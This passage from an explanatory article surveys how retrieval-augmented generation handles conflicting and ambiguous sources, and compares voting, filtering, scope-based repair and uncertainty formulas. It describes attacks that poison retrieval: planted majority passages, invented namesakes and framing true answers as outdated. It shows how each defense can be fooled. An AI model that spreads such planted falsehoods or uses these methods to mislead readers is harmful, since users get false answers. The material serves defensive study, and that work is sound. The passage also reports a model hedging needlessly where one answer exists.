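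The later rounds of debate seem to matter less than the first. With Llama on FaithEval, one round with the aggregator reached 37.8 percent, compared with 27.3 for a single prompt, and two more rounds added 5.3 points. On RAMDocs, the extra rounds added only about one point to the share of given answers that were correct. Reading documents separately may explain much of the benefit. Lee, Park and Lim (2026), in *To Isolate or to Score?*, tested separate reading on other questions, each with one right answer. A small Llama model improved from 13.9 to 50.6 percent when it answered from randomly chosen documents one at a time and took the most common answer. A stronger Qwen model did not benefit.

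Astute RAG did better than a single prompt on FaithEval with all three models, and worse on *AmbigDocs* with all three. It has the language model write passages from memory, groups these with the retrieved passages according to whether they agree, and compares the groups by source, confirmation and frequency. This helps when one group is right and the others are wrong. Its use of memory might explain the losses on *AmbigDocs*. Without any passages, the models gave all the valid answers to at most 4.3 percent of the *AmbigDocs* questions, and they usually failed by naming only one. A remembered passage about the basketball player would count as further confirmation of 1963 but not of 1956. An instruction to choose only one answer cannot explain the losses, because Wang and colleagues told Astute RAG to select every well-supported answer.

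### Recent scores on RAMDocs

The newest scores, from November 2026, are lower than those of Wang and colleagues. *A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Lee, Eo and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models with between 4 and 70 billion parameters. Given the first five documents for each question, the models scored between 14.0 and 21.6 percent. When each model first rated the documents for relevance and kept the best five, the scores were between 14.2 and 22.8 percent, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored highest.

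These scores do not show that models have become worse, because most of the models are much smaller than those Wang and colleagues used, the five-document limit can exclude evidence, and the standard prompt did not ask for every supported answer. Asking for all of them raised Mistral-7B's accuracy by one to three points. None of the five models is a frontier model, so the scores are also weak evidence of what the strongest current models can do.

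More elaborate assessment did not reliably help. One version combined relevance with consistency between documents and an adjustment favoring majority-supported and recent claims. With Mistral-7B and only three documents in context, it scored 65.8 percent on single-answer questions from Cattan and colleagues, compared with 63.7 percent for relevance alone. On RAMDocs it scored 18.6 percent, compared with 19.2 percent for relevance alone. Both differences could be chance, but their directions are consistent with the idea that favoring the majority helps only when there is one right answer.

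RAMDocs is also easier than an attack in one way. A document with a correct answer comes first for 476 of its 500 questions, whereas in an attack the planted passages often rank at the top. Without filtering, shuffling the documents lowered accuracy by 1.4 points on average.

### How defenses delete valid answers

A reader trained with one reference answer per question can learn to leave out other valid answers. Suppose a training question asks when Michael Jordan was born and the reference answer is 1963. A reader that usually names two men called Michael Jordan and gives both birth years might assign the bare answer "1963" a probability of only 0.02, for a loss of −ln 0.02, or 3.91. A reader that confidently answers 1998 and assigns "1963" the same probability has the same loss, so training discourages the complete answer as strongly as the false one.

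Varying the reference does not solve this. If 80 percent of such examples use the player's year and 20 percent the professor's, the average loss is lowest when the reader assigns a probability of 0.8 to 1963 and 0.2 to 1956. A reader that always picks its most likely answer will then output 1963 every time.

Voting and filtering can remove valid answers even when training has not. The table shows the results of applying four simple rules to five passages about Michael Jordan. The correct response in every column includes both 1963 and 1956.

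| Rule | Three for 1963, one for 1956, one false passage giving the player 1998 | One for 1963, one for 1956, three false passages giving the player 1998 | Three for 1963, one for 1956, one false passage giving an invented namesake 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the most common year | 1963 | 1998 | 1963 |
| List every year | 1963, 1956, 1998 | 1963, 1956, 1998 | 1963, 1956, 1998 |
| Remove the largest agreeing group and list the rest | 1956, 1998 | 1963, 1956 | 1956, 1998 |
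| Give the most common year for each person | 1963, 1956 | 1998, 1956 | 1963, 1956, 1998 |

When a question has several valid answers, a majority vote among the retrieved passages never includes the less common ones. Removing the largest group of agreeing passages works only when the attacker wrote that group. Listing every answer in the retrieved passages never omits a valid answer found there, but anyone who plants one passage can add a false answer to the list.

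Requiring a minimum number of supporting passages can exclude valid answers without keeping out false ones. In RAMDocs, a valid answer may have a single supporting document while a false one has two, so a threshold of two would exclude the valid answer and admit the false one.

### Separating the readings first

The last rule in the table first divides the passages by the person they describe, and compares only passages about the same person. This seems the best remedy for ambiguity, because the professor's single page no longer has to compete with the player's three. He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets*, give a general form of the idea. Let F be all the claims and C₁, …, C_m be groups, called scopes, within which claims must be consistent. Their method, QXR, looks for the largest set F′ of claims to keep such that

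F′ ∩ Cᵢ is consistent for every i.

A scope could contain all the claims about one person. Within each scope, a language model judges whether claims can be true together, and QXR searches for the smallest conflicting groups. It then tries to delete as few claims as possible while breaking every conflict.

The four passages contain three claims about the basketball player: he was born in 1963, he was born in 1998, and he joined the Bulls in 1984. The 1998 claim conflicts with both of the others, so deleting it alone removes every conflict. The Bulls passage, described as useless in the model explanation, therefore breaks the tie between the two birth years. The professor's birth year, 1956, is in a separate scope and stays.

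However, if the attacker plants three passages with the year 1998, removing them takes three deletions, while removing the two true claims takes only two, so the method would keep the false year. Separating the readings protects valid answers from one another but not from a planted majority. To resist such a majority, a defense would still need evidence about the origins or reliability of the passages within each reading.

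In tests based on fact-checking data and conflicting retrieved passages, QXR kept substantially more valid claims than a language model that judged the whole set at once. But QXR receives the scopes as input, and a real system has to work them out. Cattan and colleagues found that search results for "When did Toyota first come?" gave dates such as 1933, 1937 and 1955. The dates seemed to conflict in the short excerpts, but the full articles showed that they referred to different things, including company divisions and first car releases.

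*X-MADAM-RAG* (2026) tests a related approach on Chinese and English passages. The system extracts an answer from each document, groups the candidates and then combines them. It did better than a single call to a language model on passages written from templates, but that test was easy, because simple extraction rules scored perfectly on it. On more natural text, the system did worse than a single call. A version with privileged information still scored perfectly, which suggests that the difficulty is in extracting the right facts rather than combining them.

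An attacker can also exploit the separation by inventing a namesake, as in the last column of the table. For example, a planted passage could describe a second Tarn Bridge, in the next county, that opened in 1934. The passage does not contradict any facts about the real bridge, so a check within each reading finds no conflict and the reader presents 1934 as a valid alternative. RAMDocs does not measure this weakness because its false documents change the answer but keep the subject.

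Checking subjects against a list of known ones, such as Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, could expose some invented namesakes, but it would also cast doubt on real subjects too obscure to be listed. Requiring two sources for every new subject has the same drawback, and the attacker can write both sources.

Attackers can imitate other legitimate conflicts besides ambiguity. The planted passages in CorruptRAG present the correct answer as outdated, so a reader that always prefers the newest information would accept them. A few planted articles could also make a settled fact look contested, and a reader that reports every dispute neutrally would present the false claim as one side of a debate.

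### Reporting the conflict

When a model cannot tell which passages are right, it can describe the disagreement. Models often fail to do this without help. Cattan and colleagues found that six model configurations gave the appropriate type of response 59.4 to 68.3 percent of the time with an ordinary prompt. Telling the models the type of conflict raised the rate by 24 points on average. Asking them to predict the type first raised it by only 9 points, and the best model predicted the type correctly 65.3 percent of the time.

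Looking for conflicts can also create unnecessary doubt. When Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted the type of conflict first, it responded appropriately to 73.3 percent of contested questions, up from 36.2 percent, but on questions without any conflict its rate fell from 78.4 to 74.7 percent. In a sample of its errors, Cattan and colleagues found that the model often gave only one answer or opinion when there were several, and that it also hedged when there was a single up-to-date answer.

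*EVIDENTIALRAG*, by Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha (2026), decides by formula whether to answer, report a conflict or abstain. A small language model scores how strongly each passage supports each candidate answer. For a passage with total evidence E and M candidate answers, the belief in an answer is its evidence divided by E + M, and the passage's uncertainty is M/(E + M). When the method combines two passages, the new uncertainty is

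U = h + 0.6·K,

where h is the product of their uncertainties and K is the total belief they place on different answers. It answers directly if the final U is below 0.35, reports the conflict up to 0.65, and abstains from there on.

Suppose one passage says Michael Jordan was born in 1963, another says 1956, and each has 8 units of evidence. Each has a belief of 0.8 in its own answer and an uncertainty of 0.2, so K is 0.64, h is 0.04 and U is 0.42. The system reports a conflict because it treats different dates as incompatible. It may therefore tell the user that the sources disagree about Jordan's birth year, even though they describe two different men with the same name and do not contradict each other.

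Repetition can also keep this method from detecting a conflict. Suppose three planted passages date the Tarn Bridge to 1934, one honest passage dates it to 1931, and all four are equally strong. If the method combines the honest passage last, the uncertainty U is 0.48 and the system reports the disagreement. If the honest passage comes first, each planted passage lowers U, which ends at 0.08, and the system answers 1934 without reporting the disagreement. The formula does not discount passages that share an origin.

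Hossain and colleagues tested the method on questions with unreliable or contradictory evidence. They call these questions ambiguous, though the questions need not have several readings. Unsupported or contradicted claims appeared in 34.8 percent of responses, compared with 45.3 percent for a method that checks and corrects retrieval. The new method also recognized conflicts more often (51.2 versus 35.2 percent) and abstained more often (39.2 versus 25.1 percent). It took 1.7 times as long as ordinary RAG.

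Training can teach a model when to refuse to answer. In *From Evidence to Judgment*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2025) trained four models to judge each document, name the type of conflict, and then answer or refuse. The F1 score for refusals, which is 1 when a model refuses exactly the questions it should, was at most 0.429 before training and at least 0.826 afterwards. With a short prompt, models trained only on the final answers did worse on every measure. The main benefit of the full training was in deciding whether to answer, since it did not consistently improve how often models adopted the correct answer when there was only one.

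People can also settle some conflicts. *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a system for users' own documents that checks for contradictions when someone uploads a file, asks that person to resolve them, and shows any conflicts it finds later as warnings. When a question is ambiguous, the model can ask what the user means. *A Small Model Asks Better* (2026) studies such clarifying questions, for example when a user requests the opening hours of "the park" and the collection covers several parks. Asking "the basketball player or the professor?" avoids giving the user an unwanted list, but if the options come from the retrieved passages, they can include an invented person with the same name.
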